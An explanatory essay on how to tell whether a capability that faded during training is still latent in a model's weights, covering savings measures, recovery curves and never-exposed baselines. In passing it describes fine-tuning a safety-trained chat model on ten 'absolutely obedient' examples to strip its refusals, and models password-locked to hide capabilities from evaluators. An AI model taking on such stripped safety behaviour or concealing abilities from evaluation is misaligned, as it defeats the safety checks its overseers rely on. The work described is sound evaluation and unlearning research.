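# Controls and baselines for showing that a faded capability is latent

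## Why a capability that returns quickly may or may not have been there all along

Neural networks can lose abilities during training as well as gain them. Training gradually adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and developers save copies called checkpoints along the way. Comparing checkpoints sometimes shows that a model could do something halfway through training that it can no longer do at the end. A short round of further training may then bring the ability back, but it is hard to tell from this alone whether the ability was there all along.

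In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, on AdvBench, a collection of such requests. Its safety score was 100%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and the score fell to 0%. Finally, they trained it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the score returned to about 99%.

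Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had kept what it once learned. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, and they find it implausible that ten could undo all of it. They may be right, but refusing is easy to learn, and the three scores cannot rule out that a similar model with no safety training might also have learned it from ten examples.

A *faded capability* is one that a model showed earlier in training but no longer shows on the same test. It is *latent* if the weights still store it but ordinary testing does not bring it out, and *erased* if the weights keep nothing that would help restore it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small, narrow dataset. *Recovery training* is fine-tuning done to see whether a faded capability returns.

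A capability can fade without anyone trying to remove it. In *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, the model's score on the search test NQ fell from 45.2 to 14.6 as soon as training moved on to e-commerce, and the last stage raised it only to 33.5.

Whether a faded capability is latent or erased depends on the model's weights, and two models can fail a test in the same way for different reasons. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) demonstrates this with unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability (here Korean, or multiplication and division). The unlearned models relearned quickly. Randomly initialised networks trained to copy them showed the same lack of ability but relearned substantially more slowly. Unlearning deliberately targets a capability, so these speeds are a poor guide to how quickly one that faded through neglect would return.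 But in that case too, models that fail a test equally can have different weights, which the test doesn't reveal.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal, partial definition of having a capability. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

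Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French to English. They consider it reasonable to prompt the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French-English dictionary in the prompt, since a model that knew no French could look the words up. They add that it is difficult to prove a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found.

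An acknowledged limitation of the definition is that it excludes capabilities that no prompt elicits but that fine-tuning easily could. A faded capability may be one of these, since every known prompt may fail while a few training updates bring it back. A latent capability therefore need not be one that the model possesses in this sense. "Latent" is broader and covers whatever the weights store, however it is elicited.

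Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a good answer to a reasonable prompt must draw on what the weights already contained. Fine-tuning does change them, and may itself add the capability. Recovery training therefore needs its own version of the rule against putting a dictionary in the prompt. That version is much harder to apply because nobody can tell from reading ten training examples how much a model will learn from them, whereas anyone can spot a dictionary in a prompt.

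Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning undid safety training in earlier work, it was not always clear whether the fine-tuning elicited a hidden ability or re-introduced a lost one. They avoided this problem by building models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so they knew the ability was there. Researchers have no such assurance about a capability that faded in ordinary training.

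Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one. They point out that a model may get the same score before fine-tuning whether the capability is latent or absent. The difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information.

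### Five explanations of a quick return

**The whole capability is still there and something blocks it.** This happened in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for the two groups (home towns, employers and so on) came from separate lists. The model was then fine-tuned only on new people, whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as the same training continued. No fact about A appeared in that training, so the recovery must have drawn on something that survived.

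Palit and colleagues propose that fine-tuning first pushes the internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction, towards the answers on B's list. The differences between the facts remain. When they subtracted the common part from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained. In OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, they removed a single direction from each weight update and recovered most of the lost facts. These experiments were not designed to suppress anything, so they bear fairly directly on ordinary fading. However, recalling facts is simpler than exercising a skill, and they tested only one pretrained model.

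**Some parts of the capability are still there.** In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. A model that moved from German to French soon did about as badly on German as it would have on shuffled input. When German training resumed, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than one that had heard only French, and in 12.8% fewer than one that had gone from English to French. The surviving traces of German were mainly in the earliest layers, which process sound at a level below individual speech sounds. Swapping those layers with the French-only model's reduced the advantage more than swapping any others. The higher layers kept almost no trace of German, so the model had to relearn most of it.

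**Nothing specific is left, but the model learns fast.** In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, needed a median of about four updates to learn an invented fact it had never seen. It relearned a partly forgotten fact about 0.7 updates sooner than it learned a matched new one, a saving Zhou puts at roughly 18% of the updates needed to learn from scratch. The return of a lost fact after three or four updates is therefore, on its own, almost no evidence of whether the model had stored it.

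A capability may return quickly because the model copied the answers from the recovery data, a problem known as leakage. This is fairly easy to rule out with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because one person's birthday cannot be worked out from another's. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on the birthdays, universities and employers of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Its accuracy on those questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of training on new people. They then retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly, and still answered 96% correctly when the recovery began from the end of the training on new people.

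Similarly, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that mathematical skill lost in later fine-tuning returned after brief training on chat responses from non-mathematical sources.

**The model relearned only the answer format.** Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found that 24% of the answers skipped the format the prompt had requested. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, cut that share to 2.5%. A grader that reads only the requested final line would record a loss of ability followed by a recovery, regardless of what the model knew. Even a model that doesn't know the answers can appear to recover an ability this way. On a test with four options per question, it scores zero if it stops naming an option, and about 25% by guessing once it relearns to name one.

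The format and storage explanations can both be true, though. If a model regains the format and then gives the right birthdays, it had stored the birthdays. Zheng and colleagues make a similar argument when they split performance into "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a given task, and the knowledge itself. When the right answers return with the format, the format explanation casts doubt on whether the knowledge was lost, but doesn't undermine the claim that it was latent.

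The table shows what each explanation predicts. A *never-exposed model* is trained like the model under test, but without the data that produced the capability. The last column compares the return of the faded capability with learning an unrelated task of similar difficulty.

| Explanation | Speed against a never-exposed model | Items left out of the recovery data | Learning an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
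| Whole capability stored but suppressed | Much faster | Return along with the retrained items | Much slower than the recovery |
| Some parts stored | Somewhat faster | Return in part, or after more training | Somewhat slower, unless the task uses the same parts |
| Nothing specific stored; fast learner | No faster | Improve only where a general rule covers them | About as fast as the recovery |
| Recovery data supplied the answers | No faster | Stay lost | As fast, if its training data also contain the test answers |
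| Only the answer format relearned | No faster at picking up the format | Rise together, as far as existing knowledge or guessing allows | Scores rise as fast, if the format was the only obstacle there too |

No column is enough by itself. Recovery on items left out of the recovery data is excellent evidence that knowledge of birthdays was latent, because no rule connects one birthday with the next. It is weak evidence for refusals, because "decline harmful requests" is a general rule, and a fast learner that inferred it from ten examples would apply it to all the other requests too. The more a capability resembles a rule, the more the case for latency depends on the other two columns.

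Several explanations can also be true at once. The model in Zhou's experiment learned quickly and had also kept some of the capability, but fast learning accounted for most of the quick return.

### Why latency can be a matter of degree

"Latent" and "erased" sound like two states, but most of these measurements fall somewhere in between. The analysis by Palit and colleagues shows how one model can be in both conditions at the same time. They take the amount $\Delta_a(t)$ by which the model's output scores for an old fact $a$ have moved after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, and split it in two:

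$$\Delta_a(t) = \bar{\Delta}(t) + r_a(t).$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}(t)$ is the common part, the average movement of all old facts about one attribute (such as home town), and $r_a(t)$ is the remaining movement specific to an individual fact. The common part hides the old facts, and further training can reverse it. The individual parts accumulate and cause lasting loss. A checkpoint taken midway contains both kinds of movement.

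In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the rules. The deleted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. But the models could still interpret a deleted rule in the input and use it to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more steps.

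The learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update, helps to explain the gap. If the data push a weight steadily in one direction, it moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a given distance therefore takes a time proportional to $1/\eta$ in the steady case and $1/\eta^2$ in the random one. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the time to lose the behaviour scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time to lose the internal representations scaled as $1/\eta^2$. On this account, the new data suppress the old behaviour directly, while noise slowly erases the representations.

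A model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved in much the same way. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth English-only step. At first, French came back immediately when French text returned to the training data, but after more English-only training the model relearned it far less readily.

Recovery time in the artificial grammar also rose gradually with the length of fine-tuning. For a long stretch, rules at the upper three levels came back faster than a randomly initialised network could learn them. When recovery started from the latest checkpoint, only the top level kept that advantage, and the other three took longer than learning from scratch. These recovery times come from a single training run. Recovery time began to rise while the internal representations of the deleted rules were still intact, because longer fine-tuning also made those rules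 steadily less probable, and recovery training had to undo that first. Recovery time therefore depends on how strongly a capability has been suppressed as well as how much of it is left.

The size of a partial return does not show how much of the capability was latent. In *ACLArena*, the search score regained about 62% of what it had lost, but the last training stage may have taught the model some of that from scratch, and may also have left some of the surviving capability suppressed.

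## Relearning speed as a measure of what was kept

Psychologists faced this problem in people long before it arose in neural networks. Someone who cannot recall a list may have lost it, or may still retain parts of it that a recall test doesn't detect. In *The Six R's of Remembering*, MacLeod describes how Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory in 1885. He learned a list of nonsense syllables, waited, and then relearned it, counting the trials each time. If he needed fewer trials the second time, he took this as evidence that he had retained something.

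The trials he spared are the *savings*, usually given as a fraction of the original cost:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{C_1 - C_2}{C_1}$$

Here $C_1$ is the amount of practice needed to learn the material the first time and $C_2$ the amount needed to relearn it, in trials, minutes or any other unit. If a list takes 20 trials to learn and 14 to relearn a month later, savings are (20 − 14)/20, or 30%. Savings of zero mean relearning took as long as first learning.

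Measuring relearning speed doesn't require the learner to remember having seen the list before, so MacLeod credits Ebbinghaus with the first measure of memory that works without awareness. The measure similarly suits neural networks because it doesn't depend on what a model can currently output.

The savings formula compares a learner with the same learner at an earlier time, who may have been worse at learning in general. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes how co-author Denis Cousineau returned to a task he had practiced for 74 hours in the late 1990s, searching displays for unfamiliar shapes. When he resumed it 22 years later, he started at about the speed he had originally reached in his twelfth session. He then switched to shapes he had never seen and had to learn to search for them, but he still did better than when he first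 began the original task, probably because he had learned how to do such tasks. Judged against his first sessions, he would have shown savings even for the new shapes.

### Comparing old items with new ones

The psychologist Thomas Nelson avoided this weakness by comparing old items with new ones learned at the same time. Groninger and Groninger (1980) describe his design in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*. People learned number–noun pairs and later took a memory test. They then restudied the pairs they had missed, some of which Nelson had shuffled. For example, 17–DOCTOR might stay as it was, while 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR became 44–CHAIR and 96–BOOK. Savings were the difference between relearning the unchanged pairs and learning the shuffled ones. The numbers and nouns were equally familiar in both sets of pairs and the learner was equally practised, so any difference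 had to come from the link between number and noun.

Nelson (1978) used this method and found savings for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised. According to Maxcey and colleagues, Colin MacLeod's 1988 study of pictures and words also compared old pairs with new pairings of the same material. Zhou cites both experiments as evidence that savings can reveal memories that recall or recognition tests miss.

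Groninger and Groninger suspected that Nelson's design favoured savings. His subjects had learned the pairs through recall tests, and he also measured savings by recall, which put the recognition test at a disadvantage. They therefore had 35 students learn 20 pairs through recognition tests. The students returned two to four weeks later, took a test, and then studied the old and shuffled pairs once. Among pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised, they then recalled 38.3% of the old ones and 25.3% of the shuffled ones within eight seconds. Among pairs they had recognised but not recalled, the figures were 60.0% and 27.3%. Savings therefore still appeared when the design favoured recognition, and were larger where more of the memory was still accessible.

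To avoid teaching the answers during the recognition test, the experimenters gave the students all 20 numbers and all 20 nouns to match up, rather than showing each number with its correct noun and a few wrong ones.

Shuffling can exaggerate the savings, because a faint memory of 44–BOOK may interfere with learning 44–CHAIR and slow the comparison items. But this interference cannot produce savings if no memory of 44–BOOK survives.

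A similar comparison works for sequences. Another author on the Maxcey and colleagues paper, Richard Atkinson, relearned lists of adjectives from experiments he had run 67 years earlier. Half of each list kept the original order and half was scrambled. Over 15 trials he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, without realising that the words came from his dissertation. Maxcey and colleagues treat this single case as an anecdote and report no statistics for it.

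### Savings in neural networks

In the late 1980s, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits, and then to add two. Its accuracy on the add-one problems fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the add-two problems, and to 30% after a second. They called this *catastrophic interference* and saw it as a serious problem for using such networks to model human memory, since people almost never unlearn anything completely.

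Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and saw an even steeper fall. After five epochs (passes through the problem set) on the twos, it solved an average of 2.8 of the 16 ones. To test whether it had really unlearned the ones, they trained it for 40 epochs on the ones and 40 on the twos, then retrained it on a mixture of ones and "threes", which it had never seen. Over the first 25 epochs of retraining, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A new network trained on the mixture from the start showed no significant difference between the two sets, so the ones were not just easier. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that some of the original learning had survived.

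Their most striking figure is weaker evidence of savings. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in the first five epochs of retraining, which they attribute to savings, but the network performed about as well on the threes over the same epochs. Most of the rapid recovery must therefore have come from how quickly the network could learn any problem of this kind. The savings became clear only with longer retraining.

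The difficulty check shows only that ones and threes are equally easy for a network with random weights. They might not be equally easy for a network that has just been trained on twos for 40 epochs. Training another network on twos alone and then on the mixture would have tested this. There is no obvious reason to expect a bias, since the input code for two overlaps equally with the codes for one and three.

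Savings soon became a common way to measure forgetting in networks. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a 1993 survey of such work, all the researchers it covers measured forgetting by how long a network took to relearn its original data.

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an ordinary image-recognition network on ten tasks, introduced one at a time. Each task was a yes/no question, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Half the training examples came from the newest task and the rest were split equally among the earlier ones. Training continued until accuracy on new pictures reached 95% for every task. The network needed fewer trials to relearn a task than it had needed to learn it, except that the first task took longer to relearn after the second had disrupted it.

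New tasks also became easier to learn. The second took longer than the first, but from the third onwards each took fewer trials than the one before. The pattern was much the same when the series mixed questions about colour, shape and texture, so Davidson and Mozer attribute the improvement mainly to the network getting better at processing images in general.

Ebbinghaus's formula is misleading when the network has also become faster at learning new tasks. Suppose a task took 100,000 trials to learn at first and 10,000 to relearn several tasks later. The formula gives savings of 90%. But if the network could by then learn a completely new task in 20,000 trials, having learned this task before only halved the number of trials needed.

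Nobody tried to remove anything from these networks, so in that respect they are closer to ordinary fading than unlearning experiments are. But both were small, and each learned a series of very similar tasks, so a language model that moves from mathematics to chat may keep more or less than they did. Davidson and Mozer's network also kept practising its old tasks, whereas a faded capability may have had no practice.

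### Relearning time as a test of unlearning

Unlearning researchers use the same measurement but want relearning to be slow. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define relearning time as the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover its accuracy on the unlearned material. They list two 2020 papers by Golatkar and colleagues among those that used it. A related test limits the number of training examples instead of the steps. In both tests, quick recovery counts as evidence that the unlearning was incomplete.

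How quick is quick? Chundawat and colleagues tried to settle this in 2022 by normalising relearning time by that of a model retrained without the deleted data. One can write such a comparison as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Suppose the unlearned model recovers in 6 steps. If the retrained model needs 8, the ratio is 0.75, and the unlearning may have worked fairly well. If the retrained model needs 60, the ratio is 0.1, and much of the material probably remains. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives Ebbinghaus's savings, except that $C_1$ is now the number of steps that first learning takes in a different model, one that never had the material.

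Comparing the model with one retrained from scratch without the relevant data keeps general improvement at learning from being mistaken for a kept capability, provided the two models are otherwise equally good at learning. Retraining a small image classifier takes little compute, but Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter a large language model's pretraining data and train again from scratch.

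### Four ways to read a recovery curve

A *recovery curve* plots performance against the examples or updates used in recovery training, and researchers have several ways of reducing it to one number. They can count the updates needed to reach a threshold, take the accuracy after a fixed number of updates, or measure the area under the curve, which amounts to average performance over the whole run. They can also measure the gain in log-odds. If a model gives the right answer a probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The gain is the rise since the start of recovery training:

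$$g(u) = L(u) - L(0), \qquad L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $u$ is the number of updates.

These numbers are hard to compare. Groninger and Groninger quote an earlier textbook's question about how to compare savings of 50% in relearning trials with recall of six items out of ten. Their own "percent savings" are differences in accuracy after one study trial, for instance 13 percentage points, so they are not the fraction Ebbinghaus used.

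One measure can also show savings where another shows none. In a hypothetical case with two invented facts, one new and one faded, every update triples the odds of the right answer for both. The probability of the right answer starts at 25% for the faded fact and 10% for the new one.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, new fact | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
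| Probability, faded fact | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

The faded fact reaches 90% in three updates, 25% fewer than the four the other fact needs. After two updates it is 25 percentage points ahead, and its average over the five measurements is 67%, against 50% for the other fact. But the log-odds of both facts rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, with every update, so the model learns them equally fast and the faded fact only starts higher. The higher start may well be a remnant of earlier learning, but an ordinary test can already detect it, so it isn't evidence of anything hidden.

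A ceiling can have the opposite effect and hide a large, real difference in learning speed. Suppose both facts start at 10%, but each update multiplies the odds by nine for the faded fact and by three for the new one. After two updates, the faded fact is at 90% and the new one at 50%. After eight, both are above 99.8%, so a test at that point would miss the difference. The area under the curve has the same problem if the run is long. Over 64 updates, the faded fact averages 98% and the new one 96%.

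Using log-odds does not remove ceiling effects either. If training stalls at 99%, a fact that starts at 90% can gain only 2.4 in log-odds, while one that starts at 10% can gain 6.8. The first fact, which the model still almost knew, would then appear to have negative savings.

Zhou tried to limit these problems by averaging the log-odds gain after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and subtracting the same average for comparison facts. This measure depends less on an arbitrary choice of budget than accuracy at one point does, and less on the spacing of the tests than the area under the relearning curve does. Zhou stopped at 16 updates because most facts were close to the ceiling by then. But the previously learned facts started recovery ahead of the comparison facts by more than the savings, so subtracting the starting level was not enough and Zhou had to adjust for this difference separately.

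The choice of window matters just as much. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage in probability peaked after about two updates and had almost vanished by 16. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's, the ones and threes were level for five epochs and separated later. A researcher who looked only at the start of each curve would find savings in the first case and none in the second. It is therefore safer to choose the window before seeing the results and to publish the whole curve.

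Some runs never reach the threshold, and leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it was. Zhou set the threshold at a probability of 0.9, the highest value that at least 70% of facts in a separate development set could reach, whether or not the model had learned them before. To estimate the typical time for new facts, Zhou used a method from survival analysis that accounts for unfinished runs. The result is still coarse, because the estimated saving of about 0.7 updates is smaller than any gap between successive tests and so depends on interpolation.

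Log-odds also require a known answer whose probability can be computed from the model. Many skills, such as writing a working program, have countless correct answers, so a researcher may have only the share of attempts that succeed. That share should be corrected for guessing. When Davidson and Mozer measured forgetting on their yes/no tasks, they treated 50% accuracy as no memory and 100% as complete memory, so 75% counted as half.

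It helps if different measures agree. Davidson and Mozer plotted both the trials needed to reach 95% accuracy and the accuracy after 22,500 trials, and the conditions that needed the fewest trials also had the highest accuracy. But a head start would improve both measures even if learning were no faster, so their agreement cannot rule out a head start.

### Why a count needs a baseline

Deeb and Roger's main objection to relearning time is that the number of steps or examples a model needs to recover cannot show on its own whether the information was hidden or removed, because there is no reliable baseline to compare it with. A better summary of the relearning curve does not solve this problem. Deeb and Roger add that some methods deliberately make a model slower to fine-tune, which would lengthen relearning time even if the information were still there. Their own test instead checks whether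 retraining on some facts also recovers independent facts left out of the retraining.

The original training run is a poor baseline for a capability that faded in ordinary training, even if the developer's records show how long the model took to learn it. Zheng and colleagues used a similar baseline when they compared their ten refusal examples with the 100,000 or more in typical safety training, which gives savings of 99.99% in Ebbinghaus's formula. But safety training has to cover far more than the requests in one test, and it starts from a different model. $C_1$ in the formula should be the number of those same refusal examples that a similar model without safety training would need.

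## Comparison with a model that never had the capability

To fill in $C_1$ properly, a researcher needs a second model that matches the faded one in general competence but never had the capability. It also helps to have the *pre-fade checkpoint*, a copy saved while the model still showed the capability. The fullest comparison gives all three the same recovery training. The never-exposed model sets a floor by showing how quickly a competent model learns the capability from nothing, and the pre-fade checkpoint sets a ceiling. The further the faded model rises above the floor, the stronger the case that it kept something of the capability.

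Retraining the pre-fade checkpoint on the recovery data makes the comparison fairer, even though the checkpoint already has the capability. The data can also teach the answer format or the style of the test questions, and only the faded model would benefit from that practice if the checkpoint were left untouched. The checkpoint's score is still only an approximate ceiling, because the faded model has had more training since then and may surpass it.

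### Placing the faded model between floor and ceiling

A simple index puts the three scores on one scale. It is an illustration, not an established measure:

$$I(n) = \frac{P_{\text{faded}}(n) - P_{\text{floor}}(n)}{P_{\text{ceiling}}(n) - P_{\text{floor}}(n)}$$

Here $P(n)$ is a model's score after $n$ recovery examples, with the same $n$ for all three models. An index of 0 means the faded model did no better than one that never had the capability, and 1 means it did as well as the pre-fade checkpoint.

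*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* uses a similar scale to measure how well a method prevents relearning. On that scale, 0 is the score that an ordinary unlearned model reaches after relearning, and 1 is the score of a model trained on filtered data. Subtracting a method's value on this scale from 1 gives the formula above, with the unlearned model's score after relearning as the ceiling.

The choice of floor matters a great deal. Suppose that after 50 examples the pre-fade checkpoint scores 90% and the faded model 45%. With three hypothetical floors, the index would be:

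| Floor model | Score after 50 examples | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5% | 0.47 |
| Older checkpoint | 25% | 0.31 |
| Retrained without the relevant data | 40% | 0.10 |

The faded model seems to be almost halfway to full retention when the baseline is a model with random weights, but it is barely distinguishable from the best-matched model that never had the capability.

A strongly suppressed capability can return slowly even if it is intact, so even with a good floor, the index does not measure the share of the capability that survived. The index also becomes unstable as the floor approaches the ceiling, which tends to happen during recovery training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) illustrates how fast the gap can close. It compares models of 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained on protein data,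 one of them on data filtered to limit what it learned about viruses. On viral proteins, the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results was initially 0.116 lower for the filtered model than for the unfiltered one. After both had the same fine-tuning on a mixture of data, the gap was 0.063 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.097).

A faded model that finished 0.03 above that floor would have an index of 0.48, but across the confidence interval the index would range from 0.31 to 0.91, even if the 0.03 were known exactly. The three recovery curves are therefore more informative than the index alone.

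### Why random weights make a poor floor

The simplest comparison is a *from-scratch baseline*, a randomly initialised network that gets the same recovery training. It has to learn everything during that training, including what words mean and what a question is, which a pretrained model has already learned. Almost any pretrained model would therefore outperform it, even one that never had the capability.

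A never-exposed model can be very competent. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models after removing material on weapons-relevant biology from the training text. These models did badly on questions about that material, but performed well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They could extract information about a subject that was nearly absent from their training data, which a random network cannot do.

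The same problem weakens the evidence from the artificial-grammar experiment by Luo and colleagues, which also used a random network for comparison. Their network was still trained on half of the grammar during fine-tuning, so general familiarity with such sequences might explain some of its advantage.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used a baseline that is better than its label suggests. They pretrained a small transformer on five kinds of task involving strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter appeared. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 iterations to count only the letter b, and its ability to count a declined, very sharply in some versions. Then they retrained it to count a. They call the quick return of such an ability "revival" and take it as evidence that fine-tuning left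 the ability largely unaltered.

When pretraining had included a fair amount of counting *b*, the network could count *a* well again within 100 to 1,000 iterations. When *b* had been rare, it took about 3,000. The baseline needed 4,500 iterations to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher learning rate. With $C_1 = 4{,}500$, Ebbinghaus's formula gives savings of at least 78% in the first case and about a third in the second.

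Jain and colleagues first trained their baseline to count b and then fine-tuned it to count a, although its label, "Scr. + FT", could easily suggest a network with random weights. Because the baseline was already good at a very similar task, the comparison does more than show that training helps. The match is still imperfect, since their description of the baseline mentions only counting b, while the network under test had practised five kinds of task. That broader experience may have contributed to its speed.

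A baseline with random weights appears only in an appendix, alongside a harsher test in which the network was fine-tuned to give the number of b's when prompted for the number of a's. Retraining reversed this about as quickly as it had reversed the ordinary fine-tuning, and faster than either baseline learned to count a's.

Most of these experiments were not designed to remove anything, so they resemble ordinary fading more closely than unlearning does. But the network had only about 3 million parameters, and the fine-tuning used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than pretraining. Jain and colleagues also built networks with a counting program written directly into the weights. They could revive the original ability with very small updates after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but could not revive it after fine-tuning at 0.1. A capability that fades during a stage with large updates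 may therefore be less likely to survive than these revivals suggest.

### Cheaper stand-ins for a never-exposed model

An older checkpoint from the same run requires no extra training if the developer saved one from before the capability appeared. It shares the faded model's architecture, starting weights and early data. But it has had less training, so it probably has less knowledge and learns more slowly, which would make the baseline too low and exaggerate retention. A smaller risk is that the checkpoint may have begun to acquire the capability before any test could detect it, which would understate retention.

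A smaller model is often easy to find for comparison, but size affects how much fine-tuning a model needs. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered data. Larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. A baseline measured on a small model therefore cannot simply replace one measured on a large model.

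Using a model from another training run with equal general performance avoids most of this difference in competence. That model may still be better or worse at the skills closest to the faded capability, because equal averages over many tests can hide such differences.

The comparison model's training history is a more serious problem. If researchers choose a model because it fails the test for the capability, it too may have learned the capability and stopped showing it. It would then recover as quickly as the model under test, for the same reason, and researchers would mistake a latent capability for quick learning. A failed test can't distinguish a latent capability from one that was lost or never learned. Only good records of the training data can show that the comparison model never had the capability, and developers of public models don't always release them.

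### Retraining without the relevant data

The most convincing baseline is a model trained the same way but without the relevant data. Jain and colleagues made this comparison using 91-million-parameter language models trained on short children's stories, some of which had a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them writing twists, then retrained them on stories that all had one. The control model was pretrained without any twist stories.

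One of the three methods left the models writing twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. This allows a fair comparison of how quickly they improved. Jain and colleagues tried the method at two learning rates:

| Retraining iterations | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model, first learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed model, second learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
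| Never-exposed control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models were ahead early on, but the control had caught up by 3,000 iterations.

These percentages are rough. Nearly all those that Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are close to multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% is nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. The classifier that identified the twists was also wrong about 8% of the time. The overall pattern is more persuasive. All six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 iterations, although four had also started ahead. The control was also worse at predicting the text of twist stories throughout retraining.

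The method that gave equal starting points deliberately suppressed the capability by training the models on stories without twists that were labelled as having them. The method closest to ordinary fading left twist stories out of the fine-tuning data. Those models were still writing twists in 44% or 69% of their stories when recovery began, so they provide little evidence about a capability that has disappeared.

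#### When the outputs match almost exactly

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* goes further in matching the starting points. In one experiment, the original model had learned from a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the never-exposed model only from the English. The researchers trained the original model to give the same output probabilities as the never-exposed one on text in both languages, until the probabilities were almost identical. They trained a randomly initialised network to do the same. They then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps.

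The original model learned Korean much faster than the never-exposed model and the randomly initialised copy, which learned it at about the same speed as each other. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the missing capability, had the same result. Before retraining, the models behaved almost identically on the relevant material, so the original model's advantage must have come from something in its weights that its outputs did not reveal.

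In the Korean experiment, the never-exposed model saw only half as much text in pretraining as the original, and extra training of any kind might have made the original a faster learner. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the randomly initialised copy also processed text in both languages while learning to imitate the never-exposed model, and was no faster. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers gave the never-exposed model English text in place of the arithmetic problems and trained both models for the same 1,000 steps.

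They also retrained each model at ten learning rates, because a single rate might suit one model better than another and so create or hide a difference in speed. The original model was ahead at every rate, and also when each model used its own best rate. Rathi and Radford similarly chose the fastest learning rate for each model separately.

Ordinary training does not push a model to imitate one that never had the capability, so the advantage after ordinary fading could be larger or smaller.

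Another possible baseline is a randomly initialised network trained to imitate the faded model. This copy should acquire most of the faded model's visible behaviour but little of any latent capability. Both models would then get the same recovery training. Much faster recovery in the faded model would suggest that its weights still store something of the capability. This method doesn't require identifying the data that produced the capability, which may be impossible.

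Such a copy would take a lot of compute to train, though, and might not learn as well as the original. It could also inherit traces of the capability. In the arithmetic experiments, copies of one unlearned model were less resistant to relearning than copies of others. The researchers link this to that model's poor quality, since it still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to lose the ability to solve and only 62% of those it was meant to keep solving. Partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights before the copying takes less compute. The resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one trained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining.

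#### How long a never-exposed model can take

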